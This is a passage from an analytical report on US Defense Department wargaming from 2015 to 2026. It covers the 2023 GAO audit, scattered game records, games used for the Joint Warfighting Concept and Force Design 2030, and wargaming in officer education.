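The figures on priorities are much weaker. The strategy appeared only about twenty months into the twenty-seven-month period. The match suggests that wargamers and strategists were worried about the same countries, as one would expect. The strategy's list of threats also covered China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorism, and it would have been hard to run a large game that involved none of them. The fund paid for only 20 per cent of the games in the repository during the period. Heath and Svet could have compared these with the other 80 per cent, but they did not report how many of those dealt with the same threats. If the share was also about nine in ten, the fund had not changed which threats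 people gamed.

By 2021 Heath had retired from the Army and sounded less confident. In *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, Wong and Heath (2021) still counted the sharing between organisations as significant progress, but added that entries often lacked basic information about a game's design, scenario, insights and lessons.

Wong and Heath also thought that much of what the department called wargaming was not wargaming. In some events, participants received a fixed scenario and presented a plan, with no adversary to respond and nobody to decide the outcome. Such an event could have counted towards the 2018 totals for alignment and briefings as easily as a good game. Wong and Heath wanted the department to check how often these events took place and whether each service's games always supported its own concept. They knew of little or no empirical research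 showing that wargaming improves problem-solving by individuals or organisations.

### The audit of 2023

GAO began its audit in August 2021 at the request of the House Armed Services Committee and published the report in April 2023. The audit covered analytic games but not educational ones. The auditors gathered information from more than fifty organisations, including all eleven combatant commands, and read the handbooks wargamers used. They watched an Army game and a Navy game in 2022, and attended a wargaming course and a conference. The organisations other than the commands were not a representative sample. Many of the findings are also based on what officials said, and officials have an interest in saying that they need more staff.

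GAO could not establish what the department spends on wargames. It asked 42 organisations for their costs from fiscal year 2017 to 2021, and 35 supplied figures, which came to at least $279 million. GAO warned that the total was neither complete nor reliable, because nobody has to track these costs. Since the true figure is at least that high, the incentive fund's $50 million over the same five years was at most about 18 per cent of the spending. The Joint Staff could steer that part through its awards, but no office was responsible for overseeing the rest.

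Demand had stayed high or grown since 2015. The Naval War College could meet about 40 per cent of the requests it received. Eight of the eleven combatant commands said they lacked the resources for the wargaming they needed, and some officials elsewhere in the department had cut back or cancelled games. Without dedicated staff, a command cannot quickly game a crisis developing in its own region. The shortage was already evident in 2018, when only one of ten organisations that replied to a query of command staffs planned to build a wargaming cell, according to Wong and Heath. The others added wargaming to people's existing duties or hired contractors.

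Commands differed widely in how much they relied on outsiders for wargames. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, ran nearly all its games with government staff, while Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, relied almost entirely on contractors and research centres.

Officials had doubts about some of these outside providers. At one combatant command, they wondered whether an aerospace contractor had used a game it ran to promote systems it was selling. Contractors also have a financial reason to give sponsors the results those sponsors want. Federally funded research centres are better protected because they can refuse work when a sponsor compromises their objectivity, but they do not always have the necessary knowledge. One could not properly adjudicate players' moves because it did not know about certain underwater capabilities.

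Bringing the games in-house would not remove the bias, since officials said that internal teams might also shape a game to spare their sponsor embarrassment. Wargamers at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that they could resist such pressure because they worked outside their sponsors' chain of command. This suggests that bias depends more on who can punish the wargamer for an unwelcome result than on whether the wargamer is a government employee. GAO collected accounts of bias but did not count how often it occurred, and the department had not done its own assessment.

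The auditors also found that no service had a standard curriculum or qualification for wargamers. Organisations filled posts with operations research analysts, graduates of elective courses and people who played wargames as a hobby, then trained them on the job. Good red players were especially hard to find. Most came from the intelligence agencies, and many games needed the same few experts.

### Records in many places

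The repository's managers told GAO that only sponsors who took money from the fund had to post their games, although Work and Selva's order of December 2015 had applied to every organisation. Either the order had lapsed or nobody was enforcing it.

Those who stayed away also complained that the repository was hard to navigate, that its entries had too little detail to act on, and that it could not hold anything classified above secret. Low participation itself discouraged people from taking part. Several service officials did not know that the repository existed, and others wrongly believed that nobody maintained it any more.

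In 2020 the Joint Staff's J7 directorate set up another archive, the Joint Experimentation Network, to hold data from wargames, exercises and experiments. The Army kept its records in a system called Forge, the Navy was building its own platform, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, had a separate classified archive. J7's network copied relevant material from the repository soon after the network started, but regular transfers did not follow. The Army and Navy had begun linking their systems to the network but had not finished.

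Eric Heginbotham of MIT told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, that the department struggled to collect and share games' outcomes, and even their structure and rules. Some of the secrecy was commercial. Wong and Heath describe professional wargaming as so competitive that some practitioners would not tell colleagues in their own organisation about opportunities.

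GAO did not discuss AI in the body of the audit, but its findings imply limits on any tool meant to learn from past games, such as the archive search that speakers at ITEC proposed in 2025. The auditors reported that officials who wanted to analyse many games on one scenario or adversary could not do so effectively. A language model would process the records faster than those officials, but the same gaps in the records would limit its analysis.

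If the services ran fifty games in which blue had to keep a port open, and a red cyberattack closed it in ten of them, the attack's success rate would be 20 per cent. If sponsors posted only twenty of those games to an archive and tended to hold back the embarrassing ones, the port might close in only two of the games on file. A language model using the archive would then give the success rate as 10 per cent, even if it had summarised every document correctly. Rubel's objection to pooling unlike games would also apply, especially where an entry omits the game's design.

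An officer deciding whether to commission a game also cannot tell from an empty search whether anyone has already gamed the subject. A report may exist but be in Forge, or its classification may be too high for the repository.

AI could help with one of the complaints, since a model that answers questions in plain English would make a badly organised archive easier to use. But officials at several organisations told GAO they preferred government-developed software because they could see how it worked and control the analysis. A commercial language model is hard to inspect.

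### What the department did about the audit

GAO made ten recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. At the end of October 2026, GAO listed three as closed and seven as open.

| Recommendation | Status in October 2026 | Latest reported action |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the use of internal and outside wargame providers | Open | The department assigned the study to the National Defense University; no update by December 2025 |
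| Act on the risks that the assessment finds | Open | Action was due to begin in 2024; no update by December 2025 |
| Adopt a department-wide approach to sharing wargame data | Open | The department funded a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses; no update by December 2025 |
| Choose an organisation to keep a master calendar | Open | Waiting for the data study |
| Require organisations to share their planned games | Open | Waiting for the data study and the choice of a calendar organisation |
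| Army: evaluate standard education and qualifications | Open | Planned a formal wargaming skill code and more courses, if funding allowed |
| Navy: the same | Closed | Set qualifications in 2023; developed a two-week course in 2026 |
| Marine Corps: the same | Open | Expected its new wargaming centre to standardise training |
| Air Force: the same | Closed | Set education and certification requirements |
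| Space Force: the same | Closed | Set education requirements |

All three closed recommendations concern training within a single service, so each service could make the changes by itself. The Navy now has requirements for the people who direct, develop and analyse games, and an agreement that secures intelligence support for its red cells.

The five recommendations to the Secretary of Defense cover the providers, the records and the calendar, and all five remain open. They depend on two studies. The department planned to wait for the Institute for Defense Analyses to report before choosing an organisation for the calendar, and only then to draft the rule on sharing plans. It could not reduce the risks of using outside providers until the National Defense University had identified those risks. In May 2015, Work asked for a central record of past and planned games, and more than eleven years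 later the department has not told GAO that it has a complete one.

It is unclear whether the incentive fund still exists. GAO described it as active in April 2023, still at $10 million a year, but GAO's later updates cover only its recommendations, none of which concerned the fund.

### One centre or many

In a March 2022 commentary, CNAS had proposed the more drastic remedy of creating a joint wargaming centre to unify the department's efforts. It argued that the "explosion of wargames" after Work's memorandum was largely uncoordinated, and that many reports rested on bad data and reflected the biases of institutions and individuals. Near-term games had been the easiest to organise because the services already had institutes for them. A joint centre could take on longer-term problems that those institutes had less reason to study.

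Officials across the department, however, told GAO that a "one size fits all" approach would restrict what games could offer. Wargames deal with anything from a single battle to national strategy, they argued, and a method that suits one problem may not suit another. Individual organisations already followed ten different guides to good practice. GAO compared these guides and found thirteen shared principles, which officials generally agreed were basic to a good game.

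This overlap weakens the case for making everyone game in the same way, since wargamers can agree on standards without agreeing on methods. If one team at a centre designed most of the important games, its assumptions would spread to all of them, and there would be fewer rival results to expose a mistake. The centre would also have to recruit from the same small pool of experienced wargamers as the commands, perhaps leaving them with even fewer.

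GAO took a middle course, recommending common records and a calendar but leaving the games to those who wanted them. This would help people find out about each other's work at fairly low cost, but it would not ensure that anyone gamed a problem fifteen years away. The argument for a centre is stronger for such distant problems. The oversight board Rubel proposed in 2014 might also have helped, if it had had money to commission the missing games.

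### The Office of Net Assessment

Work had relied on the Office of Net Assessment for the most distant horizon. On 13 March 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum abolishing the office. He ordered all its employees reassigned and related contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). James Baker, its director since 2015, left the post the same day.

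*Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that Hegseth meant to "rebuild" the office to fit the department's strategic priorities; he did not present the closure as permanent. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the change would focus resources on the "most pressing national security challenges". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) pointed out that Parnell did not explain how the new mission would differ from the old one. CNAS (2025) feared that the office would no longer be an independent centre of strategic thinking and called for an urgent review of the decision.

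Press reports in October 2025 said that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget. A June 2026 list of senior posts compiled by the OSD Historical Office (2026) still shows both the office and the director's position as abolished, with no successor listed. The two accounts are compatible if the new office has a lower rank. The old director was a principal adviser to the secretary, but the head of a smaller, lower-ranking office would not necessarily appear on such a list.

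Lower rank would matter because the office had no service or command behind it. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and personal relationship with the director. A focus on "pressing" challenges also fits poorly with games set more than fifteen years ahead.

The services do run some long-range games. When GAO visited, the Air Force held a game set far in the future every two years, and the Army was gaming its operations beyond 2035. But each service was examining its own future and had its own budget to defend.

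## Wargames for new concepts and new forces, 2018 to 2026

In the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, Secretary of Defense James Mattis put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism as the department's main concern. After nearly two decades of fighting insurgents, the services needed ways to fight a large modern military, and wargames were a cheap way to look for them. The strategy also endorsed a culture of experimentation, and GAO notes that wargaming is a form of experimentation. Mattis also promised broad investment in AI, but for the forces to use in war.

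The Joint Staff began changing its own wargames. Lieutenant General David Allvin, then its head of strategy, plans and policy, said the overhaul was meant to keep the strategy from becoming an academic study that sat on a shelf, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said, for example, that European Command could not properly assess the Russian threat by itself, so other commands had to take part. In February 2015, Work had worried about the same gaps between commands.

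Over the next few years, leaders cited games to support much larger decisions. The Joint Staff used them to develop a new concept for how all the services would fight together, and the Marine Corps used them to redesign itself.

### From a game to the budget

The Joint Staff wrote wargaming into its standing instructions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Implementing Joint Force Development and Design* (2019) gave the staff policy for two overlapping kinds of work. Force development adapts the existing force, looking two to seven years ahead, while force design looks five to fifteen years ahead and allows for bigger changes. The October 2022 revision, CJCSI 3030.01A, directs the Joint Staff to run the Globally Integrated Wargame series as an efficient way to assess operational needs and capabilities.

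The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Strategic Planning System* (2021), or CJCSI 3100.01E, covers the wider system that the games fit into. Near the top is the Joint Warfighting Concept, an overall account of how the services should fight together in future. Below it are four supporting concepts: command and control, contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), fires (striking targets with missiles and other weapons) and information advantage. These have to be detailed enough to examine in wargames and experiments, and the work is supposed to lead to recommendations for specific capabilities.

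If small island bases ran out of fuel within a week in a game about contested logistics, the J7 directorate, which runs the games and develops the concepts, could recommend a new way of delivering fuel. Under the 2021 system, someone would then draft a formal requirement for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chairs. The J8 directorate could also include the need in the chairman's annual advice to the secretary on what to buy, but a service would still have to fund the new delivery method.

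At each step, the finding is passed to people who did not see the game. The paper that reaches the secretary may include the conclusion about fuel but omit the umpire's assumption that red would sink half the tankers. The department has since abolished the joint requirements process, which was in the middle of this chain, and by March 2026 J8 was leading work on a replacement. The replacement will have the same problem unless findings are reported with their assumptions.

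### What counts as evidence

A single paragraph of the 2021 instruction covers wargaming and experimentation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that both offer "objective substantiation", make analysis more credible, help senior leaders judge whether an idea is valid and "provide evidentiary basis for investment decisions". The only example is the Globally Integrated Wargame series, which focuses on the Joint Warfighting Concept and its supporting concepts. The paragraph does not mention AI or any other software.

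Wargaming officials were more cautious when they spoke to GAO. They warned that no single game should justify a major decision and that nobody should rely on games alone to prove or disprove an operational concept. They wanted games run in series, alongside live exercises, modelling and other experiments. They also found it hard to trace a particular policy to a single game.

The officials and the instruction can both be right if "evidentiary basis" means a contribution to the evidence, and the paragraph refers to combining the results of several games and experiments. The word "objective" is harder to defend. The Center for Army Analysis, one of the Army's main wargaming organisations, advises sponsors that games bring out the parts of a problem that depend on people's subjective and sometimes irrational decisions. That is a good reason to hold a game, but it also means that other players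 might have produced a different result.

Bartels pointed out that games about the future often lack real data because the weapons and opponents do not exist yet. She concluded that leaders do better to use games to learn than to prove things. Wong and Heath added in War on the Rocks that the quality of scenarios, red players and courses of action varied widely and that the department rarely evaluated it. Leaders therefore had little idea how good the evidence from a game was.

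The department came closest to setting a standard in February 2022, when the deputy secretary ordered that analysis behind top-level decisions, including wargames, should be transparent, robust and well designed. The order covered only analysis presented to the secretary, the deputy secretary or the deputy's senior management group, so a service chief could still act on weaker evidence within the service.

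A Navy game that GAO's auditors watched in May 2022 shows what a game can contribute to a spending decision. More than 200 people from over 40 organisations, including Australian and Japanese players, worked on how to supply a fleet spread across the Pacific under attack. It was the second of three games, and its designers had used the results of the first and of two related games at a research centre. The Navy concluded that the most useful investments gave commanders the most flexibility, and that many of them were fairly cheap. It could use this finding to decide where to look for good investments, but not how many of anything to buy.

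The Space Force claims much more for its Schriever Wargame, which began in 2001 under the Air Force. It credits the series with influencing the National Space Policy, several strategies, space doctrine and the creation or development of combined space operations centres. The series may well have had this influence, since it has run for two decades and includes other departments, allies and companies. But the Space Force is judging its own games, and many other things influenced those policies over the same period.

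### The game of October 2020

The best-known joint game of the period took place in October 2020, when a blue team tested an early version of the Joint Warfighting Concept against an aggressive red team that had studied American methods for twenty years. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told an industry event in July 2021 that blue's approach "failed miserably" and that red "ran rings around us". The game was classified, and the department did not release its name. It may have belonged to the Globally Integrated Wargame series, which dealt with the same concept. A defence official told reporters that one of the scenarios was a battle for Taiwan.

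Hyten blamed two American habits. Blue gathered its ships, aircraft and troops to support and protect one another, which made them easy targets for an enemy with long-range missiles. Blue also relied on information reaching every unit, as American forces had in the 1991 Gulf War, but lost access to its networks almost immediately.

The Joint Staff responded with an idea called "expanded maneuver". Forces would spread out to survive but still concentrate their fire on the same targets. Suppose blue has twelve ships, and red has an even chance of finding any group and sinks every ship it finds. Blue loses six ships on average whether it keeps them together or splits them into four groups of three. But splitting them cuts the chance of losing all twelve from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent (0.5⁴), provided that finding one group does not help red find the others.

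Dispersal makes supply and coordination harder. Four groups need fuel in four places, and they can strike together only if they can still communicate, so an attack on the networks could defeat the new concept as well as the old one. Hyten therefore tied the change to work on logistics, fires, command and control, and information, the same subjects as the four supporting concepts in the 2021 instruction. The Joint Staff kept revising the concept and in 2023 put the main ideas into Joint Publication 1, its most senior doctrine.

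Because the game remains classified, outsiders have to rely mostly on Hyten's account, which doesn't settle whether red's players brought the networks down through their own moves or the designers switched them off at the start. If red's players did it, the game is some evidence that a real enemy could do the same. Otherwise, it shows only how badly blue coped without the networks. The finding about concentration is more reliable, because red knew what blue would do from what American forces usually do, and that part of the result did not depend on a table of missile hits.

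Hyten chaired the council that approved requirements, so he had the authority to act on the result, and he did, as officers had after the interwar games about relieving the Philippines. But a heavy defeat is a better reason to drop a concept than to adopt a particular replacement, which needs its own games. Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026), in *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs*, complain that the Joint Warfighting Concept changed rapidly with limited wargaming or testing.

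### Force Design 2030

General David Berger became commandant of the Marine Corps in July 2019 and soon used games to support a far more detailed set of changes. In his planning guidance, he wrote that the Corps had historically used wargaming too little to "proof" future concepts, by which he meant combining games with experiments and other analysis. According to Ambler and colleagues, the Corps ran twenty major games and several smaller ones in the first two years.

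Some of these games examined whether the Corps could counter an adversary in the Indo-Pacific with its existing concepts, in peacetime competition and in war. The Corps decided that it also needed a new concept, called stand-in forces, in which small units would stay within range of the enemy's missiles to watch enemy ships and help attack them. Berger drew similar lessons from wargaming in his March 2020 report. He concluded that units that could keep operating within missile range were more useful than units that had to withdraw to survive. He also concluded that it was essential to find the enemy's forces while staying hidden, and that units that could not keep themselves supplied would be a burden.

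That report set out Force Design 2030, a plan to shrink the Corps by about 12,000 Marines over ten years. The Corps would give up all its tanks, law enforcement battalions and bridging companies, and cut its cannon artillery batteries from 21 to 5 and its active infantry battalions from 24 to 21. The savings would help pay for 14 more rocket artillery batteries, along with anti-ship missiles and more drones.

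The lessons from the games explain the direction of these changes but not the exact numbers. A tank, for example, is hard to hide on a small island and uses a great deal of fuel. Players in a game where blue's cannon are out of range of every important target might conclude that the Corps has too many cannon, but they would not learn from the game that it should keep five batteries rather than eight. Someone had to work that out by other means or use judgement.

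In 2022 a group of retired Marine generals publicly attacked the plan. One of them, Paul Van Riper, had commanded the red forces in Millennium Challenge in 2002 and did not oppose wargaming. The critics worried most that the Corps was giving up the means to fight anywhere except on Pacific islands. They also distrusted the evidence, because most of the results were classified and outsiders could not examine them, and because the Corps was disposing of its tanks and guns before it had the new weapons or had finished testing the new units.

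The complaint about timing is partly justified. Berger announced the main cuts about eight months after he issued his guidance, so many of the twenty games in those first two years were probably played after the announcement. He could also draw on earlier games, but the later ones could only test a decision he had already made, and a Marine officer designing one would have known what that decision was.

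Wargamers at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory worked within their sponsor's chain of command, because all Marines serve under the commandant. There is no public evidence that the laboratory bent its results, but a game run by an outside organisation, with a red cell that the Corps had not chosen, would have been more convincing.

The Corps replied that games were only part of the evidence. In its 2021 update, it described a "campaign of learning" that combined wargames with exercises, experiments and analysis. In its May 2022 update, it said the results supported its choices of what to buy and what to give up, and that testing would continue with the Navy and other services. According to the same update, the Corps had planned to shrink its infantry battalions to about 735 people but raised the figure to 811 after trials with real battalions.

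The 2022 update also directed the Warfighting Laboratory to put unclassified summaries of its Force Design 2030 game reports online. The Corps planned to publish an unclassified version of every service-level game report within 90 days of the game. A summary would let critics check which scenarios the Corps had played, whether red was free to respond and whether blue had ever tried the same mission with tanks. The weapon tables would probably remain secret, so critics could not check the adjudication. The Corps's new wargaming centre at Quantico can host highly classified games, which makes it more important to publish summaries reliably.

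### What a game can prove about a force

A blue defeat in a well-run game proves that blue can lose in at least one way under the game's rules, but a victory does not prove that no such way exists, because red may have missed it. Suppose a new concept is equally likely to be sound or seriously flawed. Suppose also that blue loses 40 per cent of games with a flawed concept, because red finds and exploits the flaw, and 10 per cent with a sound one, through bad luck or a faulty table.

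On those figures, one defeat raises the probability of a flaw from 50 to 80 per cent, while one victory raises the probability that the concept is sound only from 50 to 60 per cent. Five victories in a row would raise it to about 88 per cent, but only if each game gave red a fresh chance to find the flaw. Five games with the same red players and the same tables provide little more evidence than one. The twenty major games behind Force Design 2030 are therefore strong evidence only to the extent that they differed from one another, which cannot be judged from the total.

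If every game was set on islands in the western Pacific, playing more of them would not help the Marine Corps learn how much it would miss its tanks in Korea. To learn that, the Corps would have to play the Korean scenario both with and without tanks. The case for the cuts also rests partly on a judgement that war with China matters most. That is a strategic choice, made in the 2018 strategy, which no wargame could settle.

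Simulation and live trials have to supply what games cannot. Simulation can compare five batteries with eight over thousands of runs, if its data are good. Live trials can show whether a smaller battalion can carry its equipment and keep going for a week, much as the interwar exercises tested ideas from the games. In 2022, when the Army was gaming its operations beyond 2035, it described a sensible division of labour in which it used games to identify important questions and then used modelling and simulation to study them.

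### Five games in a fixed order

Neither the Marine Corps nor the department has specified which games a force design needs or their order. Ambler and colleagues proposed a sequence of five games in March 2026. They feared that without a set sequence, a service could choose equipment before understanding the problem and then use a game to justify the choice.

| Game | Question | What the players work with | Intended result |
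|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem | Will a new problem in the next 10 to 20 years require a different force? | Projections of the future world and a possible conflict | A theory of the problem, which leaders accept or change |
| 2. Concept | Can an existing way of fighting deal with it? | Existing and planned forces, using the old concept and then the new one | A concept worth testing further |
| 3. Gaps | Can today's force carry out the concept? | Today's forces, used in new ways | A list of the places where the force fails |
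| 4. Capabilities | What must any solution be able to do? | The gaps, with analysts and engineers alongside likely users | Performance requirements |
| 5. Solutions | Which option meets the requirements best? | Competing options, some with no new equipment | Candidates for prototypes and live trials |

The ban on new equipment in the third game is the best idea in the proposal. Players who are losing will naturally ask for a better missile, and once they have it, they will spend the rest of the game on it. If they have to keep playing with today's weapons, they may discover that their main problem was something else, such as ships running out of fuel. The fifth game brings in younger and less experienced players because they are likely to use whatever the service buys.

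The second game is a fairer test than most, because both concepts face the same problem with the same forces. But a single comparison is weak evidence. If the old concept would succeed in 40 per cent of plays and the new one in 60 per cent, and the service plays each once, the new concept will succeed and the old one fail only 36 per cent of the time. The reverse will happen 16 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 48 per cent both will succeed or both will fail. Ambler and colleagues expect this game to be inconclusive and want to use it only to refine the concept for later tests. To choose between two concepts, a service would have to repeat both games many times, with different players.

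The greatest risk comes in the fourth game, where players' experiences turn into specifications. Ambler and colleagues recall that in 1935 Rear Admiral Ernest King, then head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, noted that the wargame rules for aircraft reflected opinion as much as experience, because nobody had tested naval aviation in war. A modern requirement for a missile's range could also rest partly on opinion, and once it is in a contract it looks like a fact. The proposed remedy is to record how each requirement arose, so that a service can trace an error back to the game that introduced it.

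The time required is a serious objection, because five major games in succession, at about nine months' preparation each, would take nearly four years. Ambler and colleagues would let a service adopt parts of a design early if there is evidence of their value "on their face", but a commandant in a hurry could use that exception to justify almost any change, including the removal of tanks. The three writers suggest that the department reconvene the Defense Wargaming Alignment Group to consider the sequence and make it formal. All three work for organisations involved in wargaming or related analysis, and a department-wide requirement for five games would probably bring such organisations more work.

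Ambler and colleagues do not mention AI. For the fourth game they recommend physics-based wargaming tools together with modelling and simulation, which can calculate a missile's range but cannot make an admiral's decisions. GAO's 2023 audit names two examples of wargaming software: the Joint Staff's Standard Wargame Integration Facilitation Tool and a Defense Threat Reduction Agency program on the effects of nuclear events. GAO presents both as ways to represent the battle on a computer and does not describe either as AI. The Marine Corps was already looking for AI to use in its wargames in 2018, but neither GAO nor Ambler and colleagues report any in the games behind Force Design 2030.

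## Wargaming in officer education

In 2015 wargaming courses were mostly electives, and Work and Selva only asked whether colleges should build their curricula around games. By April 2024 the Joint Chiefs were directing the heads of joint schools to emphasise methods such as wargaming.

### What the guidance asked for

The National Defense University in Washington responded early with a 12-week wargaming elective. AFCEA's *It's Game Time (Again) For War Gaming* credits Work's February memorandum with prompting it. Captain Angie Walker, who directed the university's wargaming centre, said that games bring out "the squishy side, the personal perspective" of strategic planning. She added that some officers distrusted games because a game does not give the same result every time.

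Walker did not think the games needed advanced technology, but it was hard to fit them into the curriculum. The head of one of the university's colleges said its programme packed into 11 months what would ideally take 18, so a compulsory game would have displaced something else.

A joint instruction governs the parts of officer education that deal with operations by several services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the version in force for the first five years of the revival, *CJCSI 1800.01E*, on 29 May 2015. Work's second memorandum had come out only three weeks earlier, so his ideas probably didn't have much effect on the instruction.

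In the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, Mattis wrote that professional military education had "stagnated" and put "the accomplishment of mandatory credit" ahead of lethality and ingenuity. He wanted more attention to the art and science of warfighting but did not prescribe wargames. A college could equally cite the strategy to justify replacing a lecture with a game or teaching more military history.

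In his planning guidance of July 2019, which Appleget, Kline and Burks quote at length, General Berger wrote that what the education of Marine leaders lacked most was arguably "practice in decision-making against a thinking enemy". He thought no part of war was harder to reproduce in peacetime than this, apart from the fear of violent death. He wanted "far more aggressive use" of wargaming at all levels, so that leaders would get "reps and sets" of realistic decisions.

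This was strong encouragement, and Berger could turn it into orders because he commanded the Marine Corps schools. But the passage sets no number of games and no deadline. An earlier commandant, General Charles Krulak, had already tried something similar, signing an order on military thinking and decision-making exercises in April 1997. Walters, a retired Marine colonel who teaches with wargames, recalls scattered experiments with force-on-force games that never became permanent. Marines more often used the tactical decision game, in which they read a short description of a situation and decide what orders to give. It was easy to run, but it usually ended before the enemy could respond.

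In their May 2020 vision for professional military education, the Joint Chiefs wrote that curricula should use wargames and exercises with "multiple sets and repetitions", much as Berger had. The word "should" makes this encouragement too, rather than a requirement.

Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the binding rules, *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2020), or CJCSI 1800.01F. The policy moved the schools to outcomes-based education, in which a school first states what its graduates must be able to do, then designs courses and assessments to match. The assessments should resemble, as far as possible, the conditions in which an officer would do the same work after graduating.

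A two-sided wargame meets that description well, because the student has to make a plan and then cope with an opponent's response. A planning exercise or a timed written estimate could meet it too, and the paragraphs on outcomes and assessment permit wargaming but do not mention or require it. A commentary in War on the Rocks argued that starting from a prescribed method was "antithetical to the new policy". The commentary opposed putting case studies first, but the same argument applies to putting wargames first.

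The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024), CJCSI 1800.01G, replaced those rules on 15 April 2024 and, unlike them, named wargaming. Leaders of joint schools "will emphasize" active learning through methods "such as role-based wargaming and interactive joint planning exercises". In a role-based game, each player acts as a particular commander or official.

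The instruction therefore requires active learning and gives wargaming as an example. A school could apparently comply by running planning exercises in which no enemy responds, which Wong and Heath complained were passing for wargaming. The paragraph does not specify how many games students should play or whether both sides need live players. It requires students to learn about disruptive technology but does not mention using AI to teach them.

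Even so, the Joint Chiefs have more power to enforce this instruction than Work had over his repository. They accredit the schools, which must report on compliance every November and on students' results every two years. To be accredited, a school must give priority to joint warfighting in its core curriculum. It would risk its accreditation by neglecting the subject, but probably not by teaching it well with few games.

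### Learning to decide and learning to design

The 2024 instruction treats wargaming as a way to learn about war. Officers can also study how to build a wargame, which is a different skill. A student may become a good player without ever choosing a scenario, writing rules or working out what data a sponsor needs.

Walters illustrates what playing can teach with an elective at the Army's staff college, where students refight the 1941 German advance on Moscow in a simple seven-turn board game. New players usually attack in both the north and the south, as the Germans did, because the starting positions suggest it. The northern route is shorter but runs through forests and fortifications. Some students try putting all their armoured forces in the south, where the ground is better for armour.

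The students then compare their reasoning with that of the German commanders. They learn that the Germans were short of supplies and time and could not have combined their forces in the south, a difficulty the game largely leaves out. The discussion teaches them to look for a new option and to ask why nobody took it. It depends on an instructor who knows the campaign and the limits of the game.

Instructors also have to choose a game that suits the lesson. The Moscow game has one player on each side, so it cannot show what happens when commanders on the same side disagree. At the Marine Corps War College, James Lacey used a different game to teach strategy. His students played the British and American delegations at the 1943 Casablanca conference, agreed on priorities, and then had to carry them out on the board.

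Appleget, Kline and Burks were more concerned about design. They wrote that Work's revival of wargaming had brought games back into some classrooms, but that officers still could not design their own. Joint doctrine calls for testing each course of action against both the enemy's most likely response and the most dangerous one. A plan with three courses of action therefore needs six games. They found that a combatant command plays one at best, testing the commander's favourite course of action against the enemy's most likely response.

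Appleget and two colleagues teach at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, which has run an 11-week course in wargame design since 2009. Students there had produced more than 70 games for 35 outside sponsors. Graduates who went on to the combatant commands found the training useful and asked their teachers to come and train the staff. The school created a one-week travelling version of the course and was soon running it six to eight times a year. Appleget and his colleagues want a basic design course for most mid-career officers, and a course for senior leaders on what a good game requires. They teach such courses and so benefit from demand for them, but the requests from the commands are some evidence that the demand is real.

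The Naval War College offers a similar introduction, Wargaming 101. About 37 people from 16 defence organisations attended the course's twelfth run, from 6 to 15 August 2024, according to *DOD Leaders Learn Wargaming Design at Naval War College* (U.S. Naval War College, 2024). Premdas (2025), in *DOD Leaders Complete Naval War College Course in Wargaming Design*, linked the training to the Navy's need for qualified people on fleet staffs. The Navy's two-week course of 2026 addresses the same need and helped the Navy satisfy GAO on wargamers' qualifications.

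If all twelve runs of the course had been as large as the one in August 2024, it would have trained about 440 people. That would help the Navy staff its wargaming teams, but it would not give most officers the practice Berger wanted. They would need to play wargames as students, preferably early. A contributor to CIMSEC complained that officers often do not encounter wargaming until mid-career, and proposed starting before they are commissioned.

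### Whether the games work

Teachers who use wargames are generally convinced that the games work. Walters reports that officers who repeatedly played a very complicated tactical game, with hidden enemies, failing radios and artillery that fell short, stopped expecting their plans to go perfectly. But he did not compare them with officers taught another way. They may have become more adaptable, or only better at that game.

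The clearest recent claim of improvement comes from *The Next School of War* (Tracy and Jensen, 2026), in which the president of Marine Corps University and one of its professors describe a pilot curriculum that combines classified study of modern operations with wargames and experiments in AI. They found students better able than earlier classes to explain how particular actions would serve a campaign's aims, but they call the data preliminary and say it is too early to judge the reforms. They give no figures, and the university changed the reading, the faculty's training and the games at the same time, so nobody could attribute the improvement to the games.

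The first symposium on wargaming in PME, which the Army War College held from 11 to 13 August 2026, devoted a panel to whether games can assess students' judgement. Nicholas Murray, who conceived and sponsored the event, called evaluation one of the field's "thorniest open problems" in *The First US Army War College Wargaming & Professional Military Education Symposium* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He wrote that teachers from different schools had often designed and evaluated their games in isolation, with few chances to agree on standards. Wong and Heath had pointed to the same lack of evidence in 2021.

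A proper test would be simple to design but would need many students. Suppose a college teaches half of a class of 100 through wargames and the other half through case studies, for the same number of hours. Every student then plans an unfamiliar operation, and graders mark the plans without knowing which course each student took. If 60 per cent of the wargaming group and 50 per cent of the case-study group pass, the gap could easily be due to chance. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need nearly 400 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Several colleges would have to run the test together, or one college would have to repeat it over several years.

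Such a test would still measure planning in a classroom. The 2024 instruction calls for judging joint education by how graduates perform in their later posts. That standard is better but harder to apply, because an officer who plans well three years after graduating has also had three years of experience and at least one commander to learn from.

Walters makes a more modest proposal for teachers. Tactics students would not only list the eight ways of gaining an advantage that Marine Corps doctrine describes, but also demonstrate at least four of them through moves in a game and justify each. This tests whether students can use what they have read, and their justifications help teachers tell sound decisions from lucky ones.

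The Navy has nevertheless begun to use games to help choose its admirals. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers* describes a 2026 programme that puts senior officers through wargames to "further determine their fitness to promote". The results supplement the officers' records and other existing criteria. If the Navy judged candidates by who won, luck would have a large effect. In the earlier example of a strait, if two candidates each fired eight missiles at the red destroyer, about half the time one would disable it and the other would fail. Assessors would do better to grade each candidate's reasons for ordering the attack.

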